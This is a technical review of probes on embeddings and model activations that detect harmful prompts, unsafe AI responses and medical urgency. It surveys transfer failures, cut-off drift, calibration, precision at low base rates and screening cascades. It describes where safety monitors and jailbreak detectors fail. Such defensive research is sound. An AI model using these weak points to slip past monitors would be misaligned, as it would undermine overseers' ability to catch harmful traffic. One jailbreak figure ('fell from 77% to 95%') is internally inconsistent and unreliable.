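*Reflex-Guard* trains classifiers on embeddings of user prompts, using 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval. Because each class comes from a different source, cross-validation on this set can't show whether a classifier has learned to detect harm or only to tell the two sources apart. The evaluation data include harmful prompts from other sources, 800 of them in Bengali, but a set with only harmful prompts can measure recall but not false alarms.

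Leave-one-dataset-out results depend on the choice of datasets, as Fomin points out. If the same people built several of the datasets by the same method, the held-out one is not really new and the result is too optimistic. If none of the datasets resembles the traffic the probe will be used on, the result can be too high or too low.

### Safety directions moved between corpora

In an audit of AI responses, Kadadekar directly tested how difference-in-means probes on frozen embeddings transfer to new sources. Each direction was fitted on one of the three corpora and tested on the other two, after removing prompts that occurred in both the fitting and test corpora. With four encoders, that makes 24 transfers. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the encoders, and the diagonal repeats the results for directions tested on their own corpus.

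| Fitted on | Tested on BeaverTails | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.588–0.622 | 0.648–0.698 | 0.559–0.682 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.608–0.641 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.548–0.662 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.532–0.560 | 0.544–0.579 | 0.754–0.793 |

All 24 transfers were above chance, with AUROCs from 0.532 to 0.698, but the lowest confidence bound was 0.504 and many transfers were too weak to be useful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the directions from Aegis ranked answers less accurately than answer length alone (0.595). On BeaverTails, they did no better than a baseline of twelve style features (0.561).

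Directions transferred between the two human-labelled corpora with little loss in AUROC. The direction from BeaverTails scored 0.020 to 0.040 lower on PKU-SafeRLHF than that corpus's own direction. The direction from PKU-SafeRLHF scored 0.014 to 0.023 higher on BeaverTails than BeaverTails' own direction, with a gain for every encoder. These gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the individual AUROCs, but PKU-SafeRLHF supplied about twice as many training answers, so its direction may have less sampling error. The two corpora are also closely related, since Jiaming Ji and colleagues built both and Kadadekar matched both by prompt.

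Directions moved to Aegis lost between 0.111 and 0.213. One reason may be that the Aegis answers are not matched by prompt, so a direction fitted on them can include whatever distinguishes prompts that tend to get unsafe answers. That component doesn't help on a matched test set. Directions fitted on matched answers lack it, which would hurt them on Aegis. The labels also differ, since only the Aegis labels come from language models. The audit can't separate these explanations.

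The best encoder also changed with the corpus. The averaged vectors from the two Qwen chat models beat both ordinary embedders within BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF and in transfers between them. They did worse than both in transfers to Aegis, so an operator who chose an encoder by its scores on the first two corpora would have chosen one of the worst for Aegis.

The closest evidence for user text is the Czech oncology study by Řeháček and colleagues. Its urgency probes learned the top grades from machine-written queries, and the medical urgency probe scored about as well on patients' real queries as on synthetic ones, on topics absent from the training set. This suggests that the probe can transfer to new topics and from synthetic to real text. However, all the real queries came from the same centre's logs, so the study did not test transfer to a new source, register or language.

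Results were less favourable on text written by AI agents. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) tested logistic regression on a frozen 33-million-parameter embedder for recognising text from imposter agents. On agents from the same generations as the training texts, it scored 0.814, compared with 0.993 for a classifier that used word frequencies. On other generations, its score was within 0.02 of the 0.508 reached by a small fine-tuned detector, while a larger fine-tuned model scored 0.612. Word frequencies also lost most of their signal on those generations. The embeddings lacked useful word-level information but were no more robust to the change of generation.

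### A sentiment direction from 372 sentences

Outside safety, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) used the same method as a difference-in-means probe in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*. They wanted graded sentiment scores for novels and poems, since ordinary classifiers group nearly everything as positive, neutral or negative. Their corpus, Fiction4, has 6,300 sentences from Danish hymns, Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, Ernest Hemingway's prose and Sylvia Plath's poetry. At least two people rated each sentence from 1 to 9.

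The researchers embedded the sentences with a frozen 278-million-parameter multilingual embedder. They subtracted the mean embedding of 168 sentences rated 3 or lower from that of 204 rated 7 or higher, then tested the resulting direction on the remaining sentences, including all the neutral ones. The table gives Spearman correlations with the average human rating, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. XLM-RoBERTa is a multilingual classifier fine-tuned for sentiment.

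| | Hymns (Danish) | Fairy tales (Danish) | Prose (English) | Poetry (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Agreement between human raters | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

In Lyngbaek and colleagues' figures, the direction meets or exceeds human agreement only for prose and poetry, although they say it does so in every genre. The comparison also slightly favors the direction. An average of several ratings is less noisy than one person's, so a score can correlate with the average better than the raters do with each other.

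The genre results don't test transfer to new genres, because the 372 sentences used to fit the direction came from the same four sources as the test sentences. The direction reached 0.68 on the Danish sentences and 0.60 on the English ones, but this doesn't test transfer to a new language either, because about half of the sentences used to fit it were Danish. A proper test would be to fit the direction on English sentences alone and score Danish ones.

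There is one hint that the direction might transfer between languages. When the researchers machine-translated the Danish sentences into English, the correlation was 0.65, close to the figure for the originals. If a multilingual embedder puts a sentence and its translation in nearly the same place, a direction should give both similar scores. On Danish text, the direction beat the best specialised model, which its developers had tuned to nineteenth-century novels, by only 0.01.

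For the main test of transfer, the researchers applied the same direction, without refitting it, to a second corpus, EmoBank. It has 8,870 English sentences from six kinds of text, mostly non-literary.

| | All | Letters | Blogs | Newspapers | Essays | Fiction | Travel guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

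A direction computed from two averages over a few hundred literary sentences matched a fine-tuned classifier on newspapers, blogs and fiction combined. It gained most on fiction, and Lyngbaek and colleagues suspect that it is slightly overfitted to the way fiction expresses feeling. It did worse than the classifier on letters, blogs and essays, and letters and blogs are the two categories closest to what people write to a chatbot.

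Sentiment is probably an easier attribute to probe for than risk, because most corpora contain plenty of strongly positive and strongly negative sentences. Urgency is rarer, and its signs vary more between settings. For example, an emergency in oncology looks very different from one in a message to a bank.

### Probes that learned the dataset

Most tests on harmful user prompts use activation probes. Fomin fitted logistic regression to the activations of four language models at the last token of the user's message, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin merged two of the datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn. Six of the 17 contained only harmful prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

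| Model | AUROC, five-fold cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation overstated the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The datasets' official test sets didn't correct this, giving an AUROC of 0.997 for Llama. At a probability cut-off of 0.5, the Llama probe recognised 90.8% of AdvBench's harmful prompts when AdvBench was left out of training, but only 42.8% of HarmBench's when HarmBench was left out. Results also varied unpredictably between models. The Llama probe flagged 98.9% of one dataset of attacks on AI agents, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model flagged none of it.

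A pooled AUROC can't show what kind of failure this is. As in the example of the two channels, it combines all the scores in one list, although each dataset's scores come from a different probe. Part of the loss could therefore be an offset between datasets, and harmful prompts could still rank above harmless ones within each dataset. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off has the same limitation.

Removing the single-class datasets did not close the gap between accuracy on a dataset's official test set and accuracy when the probe was trained without that dataset. The gap still averaged 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets, excluding the one that is 95% harmful. It varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one that was exactly half harmful, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. A mixed dataset may still have drawn its harmful and harmless prompts from different sources,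 which could let the probe separate them by source instead of harmfulness.

A classifier could tell from a language model's activations which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy. Fomin then deleted the 16 directions most useful for recognising the dataset, hoping to leave only the signal for harm. Leave-one-dataset-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points on average, though it rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Six other standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Removing a confounder from the vectors, which worked in the four-message example, is much harder if the confounder and the attribute share directions.

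At least on Llama, a small neural network transferred worse than logistic regression despite being more flexible, with a leave-one-dataset-out AUROC of 0.841 compared with 0.912. Sentence embeddings probably also carry dataset-specific shortcuts, because Fomin found that text embeddings were more similar within a dataset (0.635 on average) than between datasets (0.545).

An operator with several datasets can subtract the mean embedding of harmless text from that of harmful text within each dataset, then average the differences. As with matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two classes in a dataset share. This method can't use datasets that contain only one class.

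### Harmful questions and harmful instructions

Wang and colleagues report the most severe failures. They fitted probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then tested them on three new datasets, and the table gives ranges over seven language models.

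| Harmful training prompts | Harmless Dolly prompts passed | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

Each of these test sets contains one class, so the figures are the recall and the share of harmless prompts passed at a single cut-off. A bad offset alone could cause low recall, and the researchers did not report AUROCs. But moving the cut-off would not have fixed every probe. With Gemma-3-27B and ForbiddenQuestions, the probe caught no HarmBench prompts and flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts. About one in ten harmless prompts therefore scored above every harmful one, so a stricter cut-off would not have caught any harmful prompts either.

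Llorente-Saguer's results appear to show the opposite. He fitted the directions on prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench and on harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from XSTest, none of which were used in the fit. For the optimised direction, which is close to the difference in means, the AUROC averaged over his 12 models was between 0.961 and 0.979 for every pairing of a new harmful source with Alpaca or XSTest. The lowest value for any single model was 0.941.

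Both studies used Alpaca for harmless prompts and tested on HarmBench, so the harmful training prompts are a likely reason for the difference. Alpaca consists of instructions, and ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions. A probe fitted on those two can score well by labelling questions harmful and instructions harmless. HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly instructions, so such a probe would label them harmless. Llorente-Saguer's harmful and harmless training prompts were both mostly instructions, so the direction does not encode that contrast.

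Wang and colleagues' rewriting experiment supports this reading. Their probes misjudged most harmless rewrites that kept the phrasing of harmful prompts, but few of the paraphrased ones.

Llorente-Saguer also removed final punctuation, chose the best layer for each model, took the maximum over the tokens and reported AUROC, whereas Wang and colleagues read the last token of the last layer. Layer choice is unlikely to explain much, because Wang and colleagues tried the first, middle and last layers of three models and caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench prompts in every case. Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better than the support vector machine on the rewritten prompts, and probes on base models failed in the same way as probes on chat models.

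Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models themselves whether each prompt was harmful, and the answers were right for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets. Direct questioning needs no training set, so it cannot learn shortcuts from one.

### Asking the model to classify before reading it

If a model answers a question correctly when asked, a probe might be more accurate when it reads the model's activations after that question. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this on moderation, question answering and sentiment in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, and found that adding a task instruction made probes clearly more accurate.

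David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested transfer with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation on 13 benchmarks and three models. They added a short instruction after the user's message and fitted logistic regression to the activations at the instruction's last token. Nine of the benchmarks contained harmful prompts, and some of these had no harmless ones. The researchers therefore compared each benchmark's harmful prompts with one shared pool of harmless prompts to get an AUROC for all nine. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with no instruction.

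| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the input malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Label the input A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

Adding an instruction to label the input malicious or benign improved the ranking in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. Meaningless labels worked about as well. Most of the gain came where the probe had been weakest, and the Qwen probes already scored near the maximum.

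Gemma's activations suggest why the instruction worked. Without it, harmful prompts from different sources lay in different directions, and probes tested on an unseen source averaged an AUROC of 0.74. With it, the directions aligned and the average rose to 0.93. Averages can also hide losses on single datasets. On Llama, the instruction to read carefully helped on some datasets but cut the AUROC on one from 0.83 to 0.63.

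The nearest equivalent for an embedder is the instruction that many models accept before the message. In the Czech study, a description of the attribute raised the medical-urgency scores a lot, but all the queries came from one centre. David and Fomin's result is a reason to test whether an instruction also helps on a new source. Any gain could be in ranking alone, because they describe their own gain as better ranking and not better calibration, so the instruction did not make a fixed cut-off more reliable.

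### A new model and a new set of prompts

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained logistic-regression probes on the activations of four base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It then applied the probes unchanged to distilled versions that DeepSeek had made by training the base models on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model.

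The training prompts came from XSTest, whose harmless and dangerous prompts use the same alarming words. The first test always used kinds of prompt that the probe had not seen. A second test used OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts also sound harmful but come from different authors and a different method. The last column gives the share of those harmless prompts that the probe flagged at its default cut-off.

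| Base model | XSTest AUROC | XSTest AUROC after distillation | OR-Bench AUROC | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.840 | 29% |

Replacing the model changed the AUROC on XSTest by about 0.01 at most, while replacing the prompts lowered it by 0.09 to 0.24. The new model had little effect even though the difference between the mean harmful and mean harmless activations had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, a rotation of $\theta$ multiplies the separation $d'$ by $\cos\theta$. For 35 degrees that is 0.82, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.89. The measured change was even smaller, probably because part of the rotation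 was in directions that the probes ignore.

Llorente-Saguer moved difference-in-means directions from base models to their instruction-tuned versions, and AUROC fell by at most 0.010 in three model families. In Gemma-3, however, the direction rotated by 73 degrees, AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.922, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 75% to 18%.

XSTest uses the same alarming words in both classes, so its probes could not rely on those words, and they beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and text alone reached 0.640. Matching the words in 450 prompts removed one shortcut but did not teach the probes every way a harmless request can sound dangerous. The same probes flagged 3% or fewer of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so an evaluation with only routine harmless prompts would have missed the problem. OR-Bench's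 labels come from its own automated moderation, and some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about the label.

Cut-offs transferred worse than rankings. A cut-off that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which generally scored lower. The new models also shifted the scores. After distillation, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, even though their AUROC had hardly changed.

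### From synthetic messages to real ones

The most encouraging result on user text with activation probes comes from McKenzie and colleagues. They trained on synthetic messages and tested on six other datasets, five of them natural, including medical notes, doctor–patient conversations and posts about mental health. Their preferred probe reached a mean AUROC of over 0.95 on these new sources.

The training data had several features that the failed studies lacked. GPT-4o produced the high-stakes and low-stakes messages by the same process, so a message's source did not reveal its label. The messages varied in tone, length, language and style, and the researchers removed examples with words that gave away the label. However, the test was easier than real traffic. GPT-4o also labelled the test messages, and the researchers dropped every message it found ambiguous, although they checked a sample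 of its labels by hand. The probe therefore only had to match the judgement of the model that wrote its training data on clear cases.

Training the synthetic-data probe further on 32 labelled messages from the setting where it would be used was enough to improve it, and with more of these messages it outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic messages still helped when 256 real ones were available. Training on the synthetic messages first and then on the real ones worked slightly better than mixing the two sets from the start.

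A difference in means has no training to continue, so the same idea needs adapting. If an operator adds 32 local messages to thousands of synthetic ones, the class means hardly move. If the operator uses only the local messages, the direction is too noisy. With the figures from the earlier example of sampling error, 16 messages per class give a direction whose cosine with the true one is only about 0.62. The operator could instead fit a synthetic direction and a local direction separately and take a weighted average, choosing the weight using other local messages that neither direction was fitted on.

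## From a score to a decision

Even when a probe ranks messages well, someone has to choose a cut-off score to decide which ones a nurse should read. AUROC doesn't help with that choice because it depends only on the order of the scores.

With Řeháček and colleagues' two cut-offs for medical urgency, −0.043 and 0.082, queries that score −0.10, 0.02 and 0.15 get grades 0 (harmless), 1 (should call a doctor) and 2 (emergency). If an update to the embedder lowered every score by 0.13, the same queries would score −0.23, −0.11 and 0.02 and get grades 0, 0 and 1. The AUROC would stay the same because the order wouldn't change, but the patient who should call a doctor would be graded as harmless and the emergency as a case for calling a doctor.

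### Cut-offs on new traffic

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly cut-offs for jailbreak detectors can fail on user prompts. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. One detector was a logistic-regression probe on the activations of four language models, with a cut-off set to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. The same cut-off flagged between 12% and 26% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Because only 200 prompts were used to set the cut-off, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but not 12% or more.

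The probe's harmless training prompts also included some from Dolly, and the Dolly prompts used to set the cut-off scored lower than real users' prompts. An operator who sets a cut-off on synthetic calm messages like those in the training set could make the same mistake. When the researchers set the cut-off on real users' prompts instead, the false-positive rate returned to roughly 5%, but the average share of jailbreaks caught fell from 77% to 95%, depending on the model, to between 40% and 71%. The earlier figures looked good partly because the probe was flagging far more prompts than intended.

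A difference-in-means probe has the same weakness. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) fitted such probes to a language model's activations on descriptions of regulatory cases, to detect those that broke a rule. They fitted a direction and a cut-off in each of 20 domains, such as data protection or finance, and tested both in the other 19. Mean AUROC was 0.952 in the original domain and 0.943 in the others. Cut-offs set to flag 5% of compliant cases flagged a median of 7% in the other domains, but at least 26% in one in 20 transfers.

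Resetting the cut-off is easy when the risk is rare, because nearly all of an operator's unlabelled traffic is harmless. To flag 2% of messages, the operator sets the cut-off at the score that 2% of last week's messages exceeded. This keeps the number of alerts steady even if all the scores have shifted. To learn how many of those alerts are emergencies, the operator needs labelled emergencies from the same traffic.

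Without labelled hazardous examples from the new data, it can be hard to notice that a probe no longer scores hazardous inputs above harmless ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) moved activation probes between two safety benchmarks for models that read images and text. The old cut-offs flagged up to 79.5% of the harmless inputs. New cut-offs, set on harmless inputs from the new benchmark, flagged only about 5%, but the probes then caught just 6% to 14% of the hazardous inputs. Even a cut-off chosen with the test labels caught at most 15%, while probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%.

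### No misses in 28 emergencies

At their two cut-offs, Řeháček and colleagues' medical-urgency probe missed none of the 28 real emergencies in the cancer centre's logs, while the moderation model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 8. They counted an emergency as missed only if it got grade 0, because grade 1 should also lead to clinical action. The probe gave 24 emergencies grade 2 and the other 4 grade 1. When the moderation model reasoned for longer, at medium effort, it missed 12 and took 7.0 seconds per query instead of 2.9.

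Catching all 28 emergencies rules out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 10%. If the probe missed a share $p$ of all emergencies, the chance of catching 28 in a row would be $(1-p)^{28}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is 10.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this limit (10.7% here), so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 emergencies without a miss. The centre's 79,658 logged queries contained 28.

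The comparison with the moderation model is stronger. The two systems disagreed on eight of the 28 emergencies, and the probe was right every time. If both were equally likely to miss an emergency, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. However, GPT-5.4, not a clinician, labelled these 28 queries as emergencies. Among the nine real emergencies that the oncologists graded, the probe missed none and the moderation model missed one, but nine cases are too few to show whether the two systems differ.

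The probe also raised many more false alarms than the moderation model. It gave 26 of 133 harmless real queries (19.5%) a grade of 1 or 2, while the moderation model escalated none. With 133 queries, the probe's true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 27%. The rate may be lower on ordinary traffic, which includes many mundane questions, such as those about parking, because GPT-5.4 picked test queries that were likely to involve some risk.

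Any detector can miss fewer cases by flagging more, so part of the probe's advantage comes from where its cut-offs lie. The researchers chose them once, to maximise macro-F1, which doesn't account for how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. The result favoured recall partly by luck. In *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents*, which did not use text, the best model had an AUROC of 0.867, but at the cut-off that maximised F1 it identified only 30% of the adolescents who had attempted suicide. A hospital would do better to set the cut-off according to how many emergencies it can tolerate missing or how many alerts its staff can read.

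### Precision when emergencies are rare

Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 queries a day, of which 1% are emergencies. If the probe catches all 100 and flags 19.5% of the 9,900 harmless queries, it raises about 1,930 false alarms. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is then 100/2,030, or about 5%.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of messages is positive, recall is $R$ and the false-positive rate is $F$, then

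$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The table applies this to the same probe, with perfect recall, at four base rates. The last is the rate in the Czech logs, 28 in 79,658. It is only a rough guide to daily traffic because the researchers had removed duplicate queries.

| Share of emergencies | Emergencies per 10,000 queries | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 975 | 84% |
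| 10% | 1,000 | 1,755 | 36% |
| 1% | 100 | 1,930 | 5% |
| 0.035% | 3.5 | 1,949 | 0.2% |

A probe can have 84% precision on a test set with equal numbers of urgent and harmless messages, even if nearly all its alerts in practice are false. To get one real emergency for every false alarm, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the share of messages that are emergencies.

Suicidal messages to general chatbots are about as rare as emergencies in those logs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in a million. A detector that caught all 500 and flagged just 1% of the other messages would raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so its precision would again be about 5%. OpenAI accepts that useful recall requires some false positives, and compares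 the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

Low base rates also limit the precision of predictions from health records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies. The AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, but at realistic base rates the precision was only 6% to 17%. For suicide in the general population, which they put at 0.01% a year, an algorithm whose alerts raised the odds tenfold would have a precision of 0.1%. They concluded that the accuracy was too low for screening. Predicting what someone will do months later is much harder than recognising "I no longer want to live" in a message, so a text probe may well be more accurate, but its precision will also fall as the risk it detects becomes rarer.

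Whether a precision of 5% is acceptable depends on what an alert triggers. If the chatbot adds a line with the clinic's phone number, a false alert does very little harm. If a nurse spends 30 seconds on each alert, the 1,930 false alerts take 16 hours a day.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A nurse who sees a score of 0.05 can't tell how worried to be. Calibration converts scores into probabilities that match what happens, so that about one in ten messages given a probability of 10% is an emergency. To check this with a calibration curve, one groups texts by predicted probability and plots the share of positives in each group, as described in *Probability calibration*, part of the manual for the software library scikit-learn.

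The usual method is Platt scaling, which *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes as a monotonic rescaling fitted to labelled examples. For a probe's score $s$ it takes the form

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a s + b)}},$$

where the fit chooses $a$ and $b$ to make the labels as likely as possible. As long as $a$ is positive, the messages stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change.

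The base rate has a large effect on these probabilities. In the earlier example, both classes' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 and means 0.1 apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. The correct value of $a$ is the gap divided by the variance, 0.1/0.0025 = 40. If half the messages are urgent, a message scoring midway between the means has a 50% probability of being urgent, and one with the mean urgent score has 88%. If 1% are urgent, $a$ stays the same and $b$ falls by about 4.6, the logarithm of 99. Those two probabilities then fall to 1% and 7%, and about one urgent message in ten gets a probability above 50%.

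A cut-off of 50% would therefore miss 90% of the emergencies even though the probabilities are correct. If a miss is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, flagging every message whose probability exceeds $1/(1+r)$ minimizes the expected harm from errors. For $r = 99$ that cut-off is 1%, which corresponds to the midpoint, where the probe catches 84% of emergencies and flags 16% of harmless messages.

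Changing $b$ alone is enough when the base rate changes but the messages within each class stay the same. An operator can therefore calibrate on a sample with plenty of emergencies and then correct for their true frequency. But probabilities can also be wrong for other reasons, as *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) stresses for predictions of loan defaults. If patients have also started to write differently, the correction won't be enough.

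Calibration needs labelled messages of both classes, separate from those used to fit the direction. A note in Debian's *calibration.py*, a copy of scikit-learn's calibration code, requires this separation and advises against isotonic calibration, a more flexible method than Platt scaling, with far fewer than 1,000 examples. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, but it can also fail when there are few positives. *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026) applied it to a classifier that sorted patients into 14 groups. The gap between predicted and observed frequencies shrank in all three groups with at least 50 patients and grew in ten of the eleven smaller ones. A hospital with 28 known emergencies also has fewer than 50 positives, so Platt scaling could make its predictions less accurate too.

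The labelled messages should also come from the traffic that the probe will score. In Sadhu and colleagues' experiment, Platt scaling left an average gap between predicted and observed frequencies of 2 percentage points within a domain and 16 points in other domains. Calibrating on the wrong domain can be worse than not calibrating. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) rescaled the confidence scores of language-model judges with a Platt fit from other domains. The ranking stayed the same, but many scores dropped below the fixed cut-off of 0.5, so the share of judgements accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the average loss from the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

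### A cheap screen and an expensive judge

When precision is 5%, a language model can check the alerts before a person sees them. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a fast detector rejects most of the harmless messages and a slower, more accurate one judges the rest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on finding objects in images.

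*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade built on frozen embeddings at Microsoft. It classifies AI responses rather than user text, and its first stage uses logistic regression rather than difference in means. It screens for eight behaviours that might harm users psychologically over time, such as claiming to have emotions, encouraging the user to replace people with the chatbot, or promising always to agree. The training set was 47,062 responses to synthetic prompts, labelled by language models for each behaviour. A human annotator labelled 644 of the responses for at least some of the behaviours. The researchers used 70% of these to set cut-offs and the other 30% for testing.

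On the test set, logistic regression ranked the responses about as well as a neural network on the same embeddings. Its mean average precision was 0.816, against 0.811 for the network. This metric is higher when positives are nearer the top of the list, and is 1 for a perfect ranking. The uncertainty in the difference was about ten times the difference, so the network may be slightly better or worse.

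The judge was a language model that gave three answers for each behaviour, and the majority answer counted. In the cascade, the logistic regressions first screened each response with cut-offs low enough to catch at least 90% of positives in the human-labelled development set. The judge then assessed only the response-behaviour pairs that passed, and the cascade flagged a behaviour only if the judge also detected it. The table gives averages over the eight behaviours. F1 combines precision and recall.

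| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fewer judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Language-model judge | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0% |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 73% |

The cascade had the highest precision because a false alarm had to pass both stages. Its recall was almost as high as the judge's, perhaps because the logistic regressions were trained on labels from the same judging procedure and so tended to find the same cases. The test set had fewer than 200 responses and few positives for some behaviours, so the gaps between the judge and the cascade could be noise, but the reduction in judge calls is more certain.

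The cascade saves more calls when the behaviours are rare. Direct judging takes 24 calls per response, three for each of eight behaviours. On the test set, which had many positives by design, the cascade made about 6.5 calls per response. On 10,066 responses from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, it made about 0.7, which is 97.1% fewer than direct judging.

WildChat and the other outside conversations had no labels for these eight behaviours, so the researchers checked the precision of some flags by reading them. On 177 responses from a study of delusional conversations, 96.6% of the cascade's flags were correct, compared with 65.6% for logistic regression alone. The researchers could not measure recall because they never read the responses in which every detector missed a behaviour. On WildChat, the cascade flagged 1.5% of responses and the judge alone flagged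 only 0.4%, although the cascade should flag fewer because it needs the judge's agreement. The judge's answers vary somewhat between runs, but probably not enough to explain this difference.

Unmeasured recall is a particular problem for a cascade because the judge receives only the text that the first stage flags. On excerpts from Replika, a companion chatbot, the judge flagged 26.7% of responses for claiming a physical body, far more than the classifiers did. Most of these contained stage directions like those in role-play, which the researchers had excluded from the training data. Either the judge wrongly flagged fiction or the classifiers missed real cases, which the cascade would also miss.

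For the cancer centre, the second stage is the weaker one. If the 20-billion-parameter moderation model could overrule the probe, the cascade would miss the same 8 of 28 emergencies that the model misses alone. That would mean 29 missed emergencies a day on the hypothetical 10,000 queries, but the 1,930 false alarms would nearly disappear. The model escalated none of the 133 harmless queries, though this result is still consistent with a false-positive rate of about 2%, or some 220 false alarms a day.

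A safer design would send queries above the upper cut-off straight to a nurse and use the model to check only those between the two cut-offs. Only 4 of the 28 emergencies fell there, so the model could wrongly dismiss at most 4. How much work this saves depends on how many of the 26 false alarms fell in the same band. The model could also sort the nurse's queue without removing anything from it.

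### The embedder's share of the cost

Nearly all the computation goes into embedding the message. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations for each token, including the tokens of any instruction. The probe's dot product on a 4,096-number embedding takes about 8,000 operations.

The embedder still takes less compute than a judge because it generates no text. Řeháček and colleagues estimate that one embedding takes 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the judge's answer, but they measured only a thirtyfold gain in end-to-end throughput. The measured figure is better for planning, but it assumes one pass through the embedder. The moderation model graded all three attributes in a single answer, so a clinic that needed a separate embedder pass for each kind of urgency would get only about 15 times the moderation model's throughput.

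A probe that can reuse the document search's vector needs no extra embedding call. McKenzie and colleagues' activation probes similarly avoid an extra model call, because they read the layers of the large model that is already answering the user. The Microsoft cascade needs an extra call to the embedder for every response, because a search system embeds questions and not answers, but that call replaces up to 24 calls to the judge.

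The judge's computing cost may not matter much to a hospital. At 2.9 seconds per query, one graphics processor would take about eight hours to handle 10,000 queries one at a time, and less if it handled several at once. The delay is more noticeable, because a patient waits almost three seconds longer for an answer if the chatbot can't reply until the judge has finished. The system's largest cost is probably the 16 hours a day that nurses would spend on the probe's false alarms.
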